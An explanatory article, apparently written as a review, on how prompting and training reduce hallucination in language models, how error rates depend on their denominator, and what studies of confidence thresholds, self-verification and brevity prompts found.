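# Prompting versus training as ways to reduce hallucination in language models, and how to tell a threshold effect from a gradual one

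## What counts as a hallucination, and how is a reduction measured?

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with a date only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

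The words "if you know" were already an attempt to prevent the error by changing the prompt, which takes almost no effort. Developers can also train the model further or connect it to a store of documents, but both take far more work and resources. Whether prompting works as well as these methods, and whether it works only in large models, depends on what counts as an error and what the number of errors is divided by. A prompt can halve one "hallucination rate" and leave another unchanged, even when both are calculated from the same set of answers.

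A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion. Training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example answers and rewards for good answers, and developers often use this stage to reduce hallucinations. The weights stay fixed after training, and the main thing left to change is the input text. Part of that text is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages.

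### False claims and unsupported claims

"Hallucination" can mean either a false claim about the world or a claim that isn't supported by the text the model was given, which may well still be true. Suppose a user asks a model to summarize a company's annual report. If the summary correctly names the chief executive but the report never mentions her, the claim is true but unsupported. If the summary repeats a misprint of last year's revenue, the claim is false even though it matches the report.

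Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination "intrinsic" if it contradicts the user's prompt and "extrinsic" if it contradicts the training data or external reality. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination comes from asking DeepSeek-V3 to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK. The prompt contains all the information needed to answer 1, but the model returned 2 or 3 in ten trials.

The difference between false and unsupported claims matters most where a model cites sources. HalluHard, a test by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, checks separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that on research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search failed the existence check in 7% of cases and the support check in 29.5%. Checking only whether the references existed would have missed most of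 these failures. It is clearer to keep "hallucination" for false claims about the world and to call claims that their sources don't support "unsupported".

Most controlled tests use short factual questions with a single right answer, because long answers mix many claims, some too vague to grade. A hallucination here is a wrong answer given when the model could have abstained (declined to answer). This makes grading easy but the tests somewhat less realistic, since the categories of right, wrong and abstained don't cover hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912, but check".

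### Why models guess

Part of the explanation involves calibration, the agreement between a model's reported confidence and how often it is right. A weather forecaster's predictions are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance, and likewise for every other probability she gives. One way to get such a probability from a language model is P(True). The experimenter shows the model a question and its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability the model assigns to "true".

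A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. For example, a model that answers 40% of questions correctly and reports 40% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its correct and incorrect answers all have the same confidence.

The most developed account of why models guess comes from a group based mainly at OpenAI. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an article in *Nature*, start with pretraining and make a generous assumption: the training text contains no falsehoods at all. Now imagine a quiz made half of true statements drawn from that text and half of plausible false ones picked at random. Any language model can take the quiz. One counts a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number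 of plausible false statements, and as an error otherwise. The authors prove that

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate on the quiz) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually much smaller than |E|. The term δ measures a limited kind of miscalibration, the difference between the share of training text above the cut-off and the share of the model's own output above it.

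The factor of two arises because a false statement that passes the cut-off has a probability above 1/|E| of appearing in the model's output, which is more than twice its weight in the quiz. True statements that fall below the cut-off also lead to errors. They account for some share of the training text, and a calibrated model must place about the same share of its output below the cut-off. The true statements there are too few and too improbable to make up all of that share, so false statements make up the rest. Pretraining keeps δ small because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

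Arbitrary facts are the clearest case of statements a model cannot classify. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn, so a person whose birthday is absent from the training data could have been born on any day of the year. Kalai and colleagues show that, for such facts, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, which they call the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, say in a single obituary, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

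The link between facts seen once and errors on facts never seen rests on an idea from Alan Turing. He estimated the chance that the next observation will be new by the share of observations so far that had occurred only once. Many one-offs in a sample imply many more facts outside it. The exact bound is the singleton rate minus three terms: δ, a sampling term that shrinks as the data grow, and a correction that for birthdays is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The bound is nearly tight, since the paper also describes an algorithm whose error rate barely exceeds the singleton rate.

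The theorem covers calibrated models straight out of pretraining. It does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant, since a program that outputs only "I don't know" makes no errors. The paper predicts that a well-behaved assistant will be poorly calibrated in the sense of δ, because its output should no longer mirror the training text. One-off facts also don't explain every error. Models rarely miss country capitals, which recur constantly in training text, but they have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, which also recur. The paper suggests that models invent these references because they represent the material poorly. Letter-counting errors have a similar cause, since models process tokens rather than letters.

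Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain on facts it lacks, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.05, while abstaining scores zero. In their example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. Yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made many fewer errors. Developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly based on such scores. This half of the argument is plausible but less rigorous than the mathematics, because a survey of benchmarks can show that the incentive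 exists but not how much of any particular model's guessing it caused.

The classic remedy, long familiar from school examinations, is a penalty for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost L points. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). That is above zero exactly when p exceeds L/(1 + L). Call this break-even probability t, and the relation turns round to

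L = t/(1 − t)

A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Giving t points for an abstention, where t is the confidence threshold written as a fraction, and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentives.

A penalty for wrong answers cannot change a model's behavior during a test unless the prompt states it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, in which each question states how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are scored. The prompt includes a confidence threshold, t, and instructs the model to answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. In their trial on four frontier models, higher values of t led to more abstentions. They concede that real users rarely attach a number to their questions.

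### One model, two prompts, several error rates

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A model answers all 200 questions it is asked, getting 80 right and 120 wrong. Prompt A makes it decline half of them at random, which leaves 40 right and 60 wrong. Prompt B also makes it decline 100 questions, including 85 it would have got wrong, which leaves 65 right and 35 wrong. On any measure, a prompt's effect is the difference between the model's score with that prompt and its original score.

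| | No prompt | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | 80 / 120 / 0 | 40 / 60 / 100 | 65 / 35 / 100 |
| Coverage (share of questions answered) | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Right, as a share of all questions | 40% | 20% | 32.5% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 60% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 60% | 60% | 35% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 37.5% | 25.9% |
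| Net score, penalty of 1 | −40 | −20 | +30 |
| Net score, penalty of 3 | −280 | −140 | −40 |

Prompt A makes the model withhold answers at random, so it does not filter out wrong ones. Yet it halves the share of all questions that the model gets wrong, and it cuts the share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly from 100% to 37.5%. A developer could publish either number as a large fall in hallucinations. Only the share of wrong answers among answers given stays the same, at 60%, because withholding answers at random removes right and wrong ones in equal proportion. Accuracy on answered questions is therefore 40% with or without prompt A. It rises to 65% with prompt B.

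Accuracy on answered questions can also be inflated by declining to answer. A model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 199 scores 100%. The measure therefore means little without coverage, the share of questions the model answers. Prompts A and B can be compared directly on accuracy only because the model answers 100 questions under each.

If a model's net score starts below zero, a better score doesn't prove that a prompt picks out the right questions to decline. Declining questions at random moves any net score towards zero, so it raises a negative score and lowers a positive one. Prompt A therefore appears to help on this measure too, moving the score from −40 to −20. If the model had started with 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, the same prompt would have cut its score from +40 to +20.

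At a penalty of 3, even prompt B scores below a model that never answers, which scores zero. By the relation between L and t, a penalty of 3 requires answers to be right more than 75% of the time, and with prompt B they are right 65% of the time. Prompt B breaks even at a penalty of 65/35, or about 1.9, so whether it is better than never answering depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user. It improves on the unprompted model at any penalty above 15/85, or about 0.18. Plain accuracy, which sets the penalty at zero, ranks the unprompted model first, at 40%, and Kalai and colleagues object to this kind of result.

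All of these figures can be calculated from the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers, so a study that reports all three lets readers work out whichever rate they need. If a study reports only a "hallucination rate", readers have to guess which row of the table it refers to.

### Where leading models stood in autumn 2026

The firm Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their developers, publishes figures that come close to this standard. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced its test of factual recall, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm released a revised version in October 2026, after removing questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models.

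On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as of 1 November 2026, the leader depends on the measure:

- By net score, with a penalty of 1 and a range from −100 to 100, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46).
- By accuracy, as a share of all questions, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68%.
- By "hallucination rate", Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest figure, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. The denominator is every question the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part.

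Fable 5.1 got 68% of all questions right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. That is roughly 24% of the answers it gave (leaving aside partly right ones) and about 69% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate together imply that it got about 59% right and a little under 5% wrong, or 7% of the answers it gave. Fable 5.1 therefore appears to store more facts but to guess much more often when it lacks one. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, Carbon leads by 8 points. With a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2, based on the same rounded figures.

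Press reports blur these measures. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon has the best net score, but Argon has a much lower hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis' own measure. However, Argon answered fewer than half the questions correctly, which follows from its absence from the top three by net score.

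On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, as of early September 2026. It has about one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The rate means that, of every hundred questions it failed to answer correctly, it declined or partly answered 99. A model that knows very little can reach this rate if it declines to answer. Comparing small and large models on this measure alone could therefore lead someone to conclude that hallucination grows with size.

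Net scores have still risen fast. When the test came out in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead at the time to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on the same version of the test with a score of 44. The October revision made the test harder, so later scores are not comparable with these.

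Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the documents on testing and safety that accompany a new model, but they use different denominators. Anthropic grades answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain and emphasizes the net score, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, reports results on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions that the model had to answer without web search. It was correct on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%. The remaining 27% were wrong, which is 31% of the questions it answered, and the net score was about 33.

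For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reran conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. It measured the share of responses that contained any error and the share that repeated the error the user had reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns against reading the results as rates in everyday use, because even a long response counts as wrong if it contains one error, and because earlier models had already failed on these conversations.

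The blog post that launched Astra gave a simpler measure, a hallucination rate, but the published figures changed twice. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), published in *Fortune*, traced the changes through archived copies of the post. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and test set-up. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, objected that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" behind OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody can tell whether Astra's 4.2% is better or worse than the 4% that Artificial Analysis reports for Gemini 4 Argon.

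## How much can a prompt alone reduce wrong answers?

A prompt can noticeably reduce wrong answers, but the effect varies a lot between models. In a trial by Kalai and colleagues, adding the scoring rule to each question raised one model's mean score from 0.02 to 0.22 but another's only from 0.43 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect.

Prompts against hallucination ask for quite different things. The table gives an illustrative wording for each type and a rough estimate of its cost.

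| What the prompt does | Sample wording | Added cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids errors | "Do not hallucinate." | About 5 tokens |
| Permits abstention | "If you don't know the answer, say 'I don't know'." | About 15 tokens |
| States the cost of an error | "A right answer earns 1 point, 'I don't know' earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. Answer only if you are more than 75% confident." | About 40 tokens |
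| Asks for a source | "Support each claim with a quote from the documents below. Delete any claim you cannot support." | About 25 tokens, plus the documents and quotes |
| Checks the answer | "Here are two answers to the same question. Do they agree?" | At least two extra calls to the model |

Giving a model permission to abstain is an old idea. In *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*, Willison shared a user's instruction for GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to any question that made no sense. Anthropic's developer guide *Minimizing hallucinations* calls the same technique "giving Claude an out".

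For work with documents, Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* suggests a prompt that tells Claude to look for a supporting quote for every claim in its draft, delete any claim without one and mark where it was. A claim with a supporting quote can still be wrong if the document is wrong.

A prompt that only permits a model to abstain doesn't specify how unsure the model should be before it does. A model that is 60% sure of a date could reasonably answer or decline. A confidence threshold specifies when to answer, and Kalai and colleagues tested prompts that state one.

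### Stating the cost of an error

The experiment put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four frontier models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 (GPT-5.2 in the published code), Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The notes that accompany the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, describe the set-up. Each model answered every question both without a rubric and with an open rubric that set a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The researchers collected the answers without a rubric only once and rescored them at each penalty.

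At a penalty of 1, the scores show the effect of stating the rule:

| Model | Mean score, question alone | Mean score, rule stated | Gain | Most that abstaining could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

The last column follows from the first. A model that answers everything and scores 0.02 got 51% right and 49% wrong, so declining only the questions it got wrong would add 0.49 to its score. A model with the same score that already declined some questions made fewer errors and had less to gain. Stating the rule therefore gave Grok 4 at least two fifths of the possible improvement, and Gemini 3 Pro at least a tenth.

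Random abstention cannot explain these gains, because it would have lowered all four scores, which started above zero. The models must have withheld more wrong answers than right ones, or correctly answered some questions they had missed before. If Grok 4's whole gain came from abstaining, the model withheld about 865 more wrong answers than right ones. Most of the gains are also unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error of a mean score on this many questions is at most about 0.015. Gemini 3 Pro's gain of 0.03 is harder to judge without results for each question.

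It is less clear which part of the prompt reduced wrong answers. The open rubric states that the model may abstain, what the penalty for a mistake is and how confident the model should be, while the bare question includes none of this. Comparing the open rubrics with penalties of 0 and 1 would come closer to isolating the effect of the penalty, because both include a scoring rule.

All four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 when they gave a single answer without further checks. A program that never answers would have scored higher. So fewer than 75% of their answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. Prompting improved these models at a mild penalty, but it did not make single answers reliable enough for uses where a wrong answer does several times more harm than a right answer does good.

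### Can "do not hallucinate" work?

The shortest instruction in the first table is the most disputed. *Why your LLM makes mistakes even when you tell it not to*, a newsletter article, compares lines such as "You do not hallucinate. Make no mistakes" to a magic spell and claims they do nothing. One reason to agree is that the instruction names a result but not a way to reach it. A language model produces both true and false birthdays by predicting likely tokens, and it has no obvious "hallucination mode" to switch off.

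The researcher Yoav Goldberg had a similar first reaction but changed his mind. Goldberg (2024), in *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?*, argues that a model needs two things to follow any instruction:

1. It must be able to do what the instruction asks. Here, something inside the model must differ between recalling a fact and improvising one, and the model must be able to act on the difference.
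2. It must connect the words of the instruction with that ability.

For the first condition, Goldberg points to probing studies, in which researchers could infer from a model's internal activity whether a statement was a lie or a question was unanswerable. Fine-tuning could meet the second condition. Developers often train models on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. If some of the prompts contained "don't hallucinate" and the preferred answers to them were the more careful ones, the model could learn what the phrase requires. Goldberg thinks recent commercial models were probably trained this way, because the term is so common.

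Goldberg's argument shows that the instruction could work, but he doesn't measure whether it does. Researchers can read a signal from a model's internal activity, but that doesn't prove the model uses the signal when it writes. In the trial by Kalai and colleagues, stating a penalty improved scores in a way that random abstention could not, so those models probably had some usable information about which of their answers were doubtful. This supports Goldberg's first condition. It also counts against a reader's objection, below his post, that a system built purely on syntax cannot tell which possible world is the real one. If that ruled out any benefit from "do not hallucinate", it should have ruled out a benefit from the open rubric too.

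The second condition remains uncertain because outsiders rarely know what a commercial model's training data contained. An open rubric is safer because it describes the desired behavior in ordinary words and so depends much less on that condition, though it adds a few dozen tokens to the prompt.

Another reader of Goldberg's post had used the instruction and said, without giving figures, that it helped models of all sizes but helped larger ones more easily.

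### Asking twice

Kalai and colleagues also tested a consistency check, which needs no change to the wording of the question:

1. The model answers the same question twice, in separate calls.
2. A further step compares the two answers.
3. If they agree, the system returns the answer. If they disagree, it returns "I don't know".

The check works because invented answers tend to vary, as DeepSeek-V3's dates for Kalai's birthday did, but it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, which may happen with a misconception that was common in its training text.

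Asking a model the same question twice and keeping the answer only if both attempts agree also removes some right answers. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of answering a certain question correctly on each attempt. Both attempts are right only 49% of the time, so the check removes 21 percentage points of correct answers. The share of wrong answers falls from 30% to 9% if the model's wrong answer is always the same, and to zero if its wrong answers never match.

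Whether this is a good trade depends on the penalty L. Let p be the chance that one attempt is right, and take the worst case, in which all wrong answers are identical. For a model that always answers, the expected scores are

one answer: p − L(1 − p)

two matching answers: p² − L(1 − p)²

In this worst case, the check raises the expected score by (L − 1) × p(1 − p), so it makes no difference at a penalty of 1 and helps at any higher penalty. The gain is larger if the wrong answers vary. With p at 70% and a penalty of 3, the expected score rises from −0.20 to at least 0.22. On plain accuracy, the check looks harmful unless the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. It can also do harm at higher penalties if the model already abstains well. A model that either answers correctly or declines has no errors to remove, so the check would only remove right answers.

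The second answer and the comparison more than double the number of calls. According to *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, the whole experiment cost $2,778.56, and the cost per model ranged from $154.40 for Claude Opus 4.5 to $949.52 for Grok 4. Each model produced about 43,000 answers (4,326 questions, five versions of the prompt and two attempts), so an extra answer costs roughly 0.4 to 2.2 cents. That is trivial for a lawyer checking one citation, but a service that handles a million questions a day would pay about $4,000 to $22,000 more each day.

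### Checking a draft claim by claim

Comparing two whole answers works for a birthday but poorly for a biography, since two good biographies may select different facts. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed a method for longer answers. The same model performs all four steps:

1. It drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims in it.
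3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft, using the answers to correct it.

In one example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago, and it left her out of the final list.

The main design choice is whether the model can see its draft during step 3. If it can, it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. The "factored" version therefore puts each question in a separate call that doesn't include the draft. The "factor+revise" version adds another call per question to compare the new answer with the draft. With ten questions, the factored version takes 13 calls and factor+revise takes 23, compared with one for an ordinary answer.

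Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method mainly on Llama 65B, a 65-billion-parameter model with no post-training as an assistant, which they guided with a few worked examples. On 56 requests for lists, such as politicians born in Boston, the best version of the method raised the share of correct names from 17% to 36%. Wrong names fell from an average of 2.95 to 0.68 per list. Correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third that the researchers call relatively small. The trade is still worthwhile as long as a wrong name does at least about a tenth as much harm as a correct name does good.

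The gain for biographies came with a smaller loss of correct claims. The share of claims that an automatic fact-checker found to be supported rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 9.3 supported claims per biography before and 8.8 after, while unsupported claims fell from about 7.3 to 3.5. In a third test, on 418 factual questions with several answers each, a smaller share of the model's answers were wrong, and it found more of the right ones. Chain-of-Verification therefore does more than delete doubtful claims, since deletion can't add right answers.

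A model can catch some of its own errors because a narrow question about one person seems to draw out knowledge that it fails to use when it writes a list. On the Wikidata lists, only about 17% of the names in Llama's drafts were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. Open questions such as "Where was she born?" worked better than yes/no questions such as "Was she born in New York?", and in examples with ChatGPT the model tended to agree with whatever a yes/no question suggested. Asking for more thought was no substitute for verification, since adding "Let's think step by step" to prompts for Llama 2 70B Chat raised its wrong names per list from 3.93 to 8.92.

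These results come from models that are several generations old, so the size of the gains may differ in newer models. Recent work does support the idea that a narrower question helps. *PhantomBench* (2026), a collection of more than 60,000 invented terms and entities, tested 21 models with several types of prompt. The models could often identify a concept as nonexistent when asked directly whether it existed. They had more trouble when a question assumed the concept existed and asked about something else, and none abstained reliably. First asking "Does this exist?" might therefore catch errors that a general permission to abstain would miss.

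Self-checking cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. In the biography test, the search-based system PerplexityAI still did better than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a related reason to combine self-checks with retrieved documents: without outside data, a model may confirm its own wrong answer. The paper considers this a particular problem in fields such as engineering, where answers depend on detailed information that often changes.

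### Instructions that make hallucination worse

A system prompt can increase errors even if it doesn't mention accuracy. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Giskard, tested 17 models with questions in English, French and Spanish based on satirical articles and other unreliable material. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. A good answer rejects the premise, but one model described a secret agreement between Emmanuel Macron and Giorgia Meloni.

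The researchers used several neutral prompts, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", and several that asked for a brief or concise answer. Each model gave more than 400 answers with each type of prompt. Asking for brevity significantly changed the results of 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and lowered performance by up to 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant effect, although the test could have missed a small one. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave too little room to explain why a premise is false.

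The user's wording had a similar effect. When users stated a false claim confidently instead of asking whether it was true, 10 of the 17 models became significantly worse at rejecting it, and accuracy fell by up to 15%.

*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025), which describes a later edition of the benchmark, found no significant improvement in factuality between flagship models and their predecessors from 18 months before. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were better at refuting false claims put to them directly, but they had no significant advantage on leading questions or subtle false premises. The rapid rise in AA-Omniscience scores during 2026 suggests that at least some kinds of hallucination have since become less common. But the brevity result still matters for anyone choosing a model, because many products ask for short answers to save money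 or fit a small screen. A hallucination rate measured with a neutral prompt may be too low an estimate for those products.

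## Do prompts make models decline the right questions, or just more questions?

A prompt can cut wrong answers by making a model decline more questions of every kind, or by helping it pick out the questions it would get wrong. Prompts easily make models decline more often. In one test, adding a single line raised the share of questions that small models declined from 20% to 91%. There is less evidence that prompts help models decline the right questions, and the results differ from model to model.

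### Measuring the choice of questions

To judge whether a model declined the right questions, we need to know how it would have answered them. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, therefore had the model give its best guess after each abstention. They then took the share of its wrong answers that the model had withheld and subtracted the share of its right answers that it had withheld. The result, a measure from medical testing called J, is 0 if the model declines at random and 1 if it withholds every wrong answer and no right one.

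In the first section's invented example, prompt A made the model withhold half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, so J is 0. With prompt B it withheld 85 of 120 wrong answers (71%) and 15 of 80 right ones (19%), so J is 0.52.

J can rise even if a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones stays the same. Suppose a model can rank its answers fairly well from least to most reliable but gives all of them anyway, so its J is 0. A prompt that makes it withhold the least reliable third will raise J without changing the ranking. A stricter test compares methods at the same coverage and counts the right answers among those given.

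### What it takes to obey a number

An open rubric demands more than good selection, because the model must also apply the stated confidence threshold, t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, breaks this into three requirements:

1. Abstention must be an available reply.
2. The model must compare t with a probability of being right.
3. The model must have a usable estimate of that probability, and must use it.

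A prompt line that only tells the model what to say when it abstains meets just the first requirement, but it can still make the model abstain much more often. High abstention is therefore poor evidence that the model followed the threshold t. A better check is to ask the same questions again with a different t. If the model follows the threshold and its confidence in each answer stays the same, the share of questions it answers should not rise as t rises, and it should never decline a question at 50% but answer it at 90%.

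### One line against the number

Moon ran this check on 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They came from three stages of post-training in each of four open model families: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The main comparison used 500 short questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which has many obscure facts.

Each checkpoint received the rule in the wording of Kalai and colleagues. At t = 0.75, the rule instructs the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and scores an abstention as 75% correct. Each checkpoint also received a version with one more line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

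The table shows the percentage of questions that the final version of each model declined.

| Model | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Line, no rule | Line, t = 0.5 | Line, t = 0.75 | Line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 81 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
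| SmolLM3 3B | 5 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 48 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| Mean of all 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised mean abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise with t.

With the line, abstention was already at 93%, which left little room for a rise. But without the line, the models had plenty of room and still didn't abstain more at higher t. Moon also tested four other models that declined between 38% and 66% of questions with the line, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

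Rewording the rule had a larger effect than changing the value of t. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the same rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a version with point penalties produced 24%. A prompt that allowed the answer "I don't know" without giving any number produced 55%.

Models' decisions on individual questions were also inconsistent. Moon asked each question at five values of t between 0.5 and 0.99. Without the line, no fixed belief could explain a model's decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions (1.4% to 40.1% across checkpoints). For example, a model might abstain at one value of t and answer at a higher one. Moon acknowledges that the number in the prompt might change a model's beliefs, and that noise in the decisions could add some reversals.

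With the line, such reversals were rare. The models may therefore be obeying the rule but giving almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being correct. If so, their estimates are at fault. The final OLMo 3 model declined 483 of the 500 questions at t = 0.5, and its answers to those questions were right only 32% of the time, so declining was sensible on average. But with better estimates, the model could have identified many of those questions as worth answering.

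The line made the models more likely to decline questions they would have got wrong. At t = 0.75 they answered 9% of questions and got 84% of those right, compared with about 47% when Moon forbade abstention. But on these figures, they also gave up roughly five in six of the right answers they could have given.

### When the prompt supplies the probability

A model might ignore t because it has no good estimate of its chance of being correct to compare with t. Moon tested this by supplying the estimate. On 50 questions, the prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, stated the chance that the answer was correct (from 20% to 95%), added the rule, and asked the model to give the answer or abstain.

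A model that follows the rule gives the answer at t = 0.5 and abstains at t = 0.9 when the stated chance is between 60% and 85%. Moon measured how far the probability of giving the answer fell between those two values of t, then subtracted the fall at chances of 20%, 40% and 95%, where t should make no difference. The resulting score is 1 for a model that follows the rule perfectly and 0 for one that ignores t. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model that applied the rule gradually rather than at a sharp cut-off would also score below 1, but Moon's example of such a model scores 0.22, about six times the observed average.

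These models may still be able to compare two numbers, despite this result. When Moon removed the question and answer and described the choice in the abstract, the average rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the supplied probability, so they may have failed partly because they didn't rely fully on the supplied number.

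Moon's paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and it covers only short factual questions and no frontier models. The four families share training methods and data, so the 12 checkpoints are fewer than 12 independent tests. A language model graded the replies and agreed with hand-checked labels on 97% of a random sample, but it counted as abstentions many replies in which the model never explicitly declined to answer. The large effect of the extra line probably doesn't depend on how the replies were graded, but finer comparisons between a model's decisions and its confidence did change with the grader.

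### Do larger models respond to the stakes?

The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as t rose, under the same wording. Moon also cites an earlier study by Kumaran and co-authors in which large models abstained more as the confidence threshold in their instructions rose, though not by as much as the rule requires. Size may be one reason Moon's small models behaved differently, but some tests of capable models found no response to the threshold.

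Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, introduced a test called RiskEval. Their prompts gave 1 point for a right answer, none for abstaining, and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The confidence above which answering scores better on average than abstaining therefore ranged from 9% to 99%. They tested models including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 on school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

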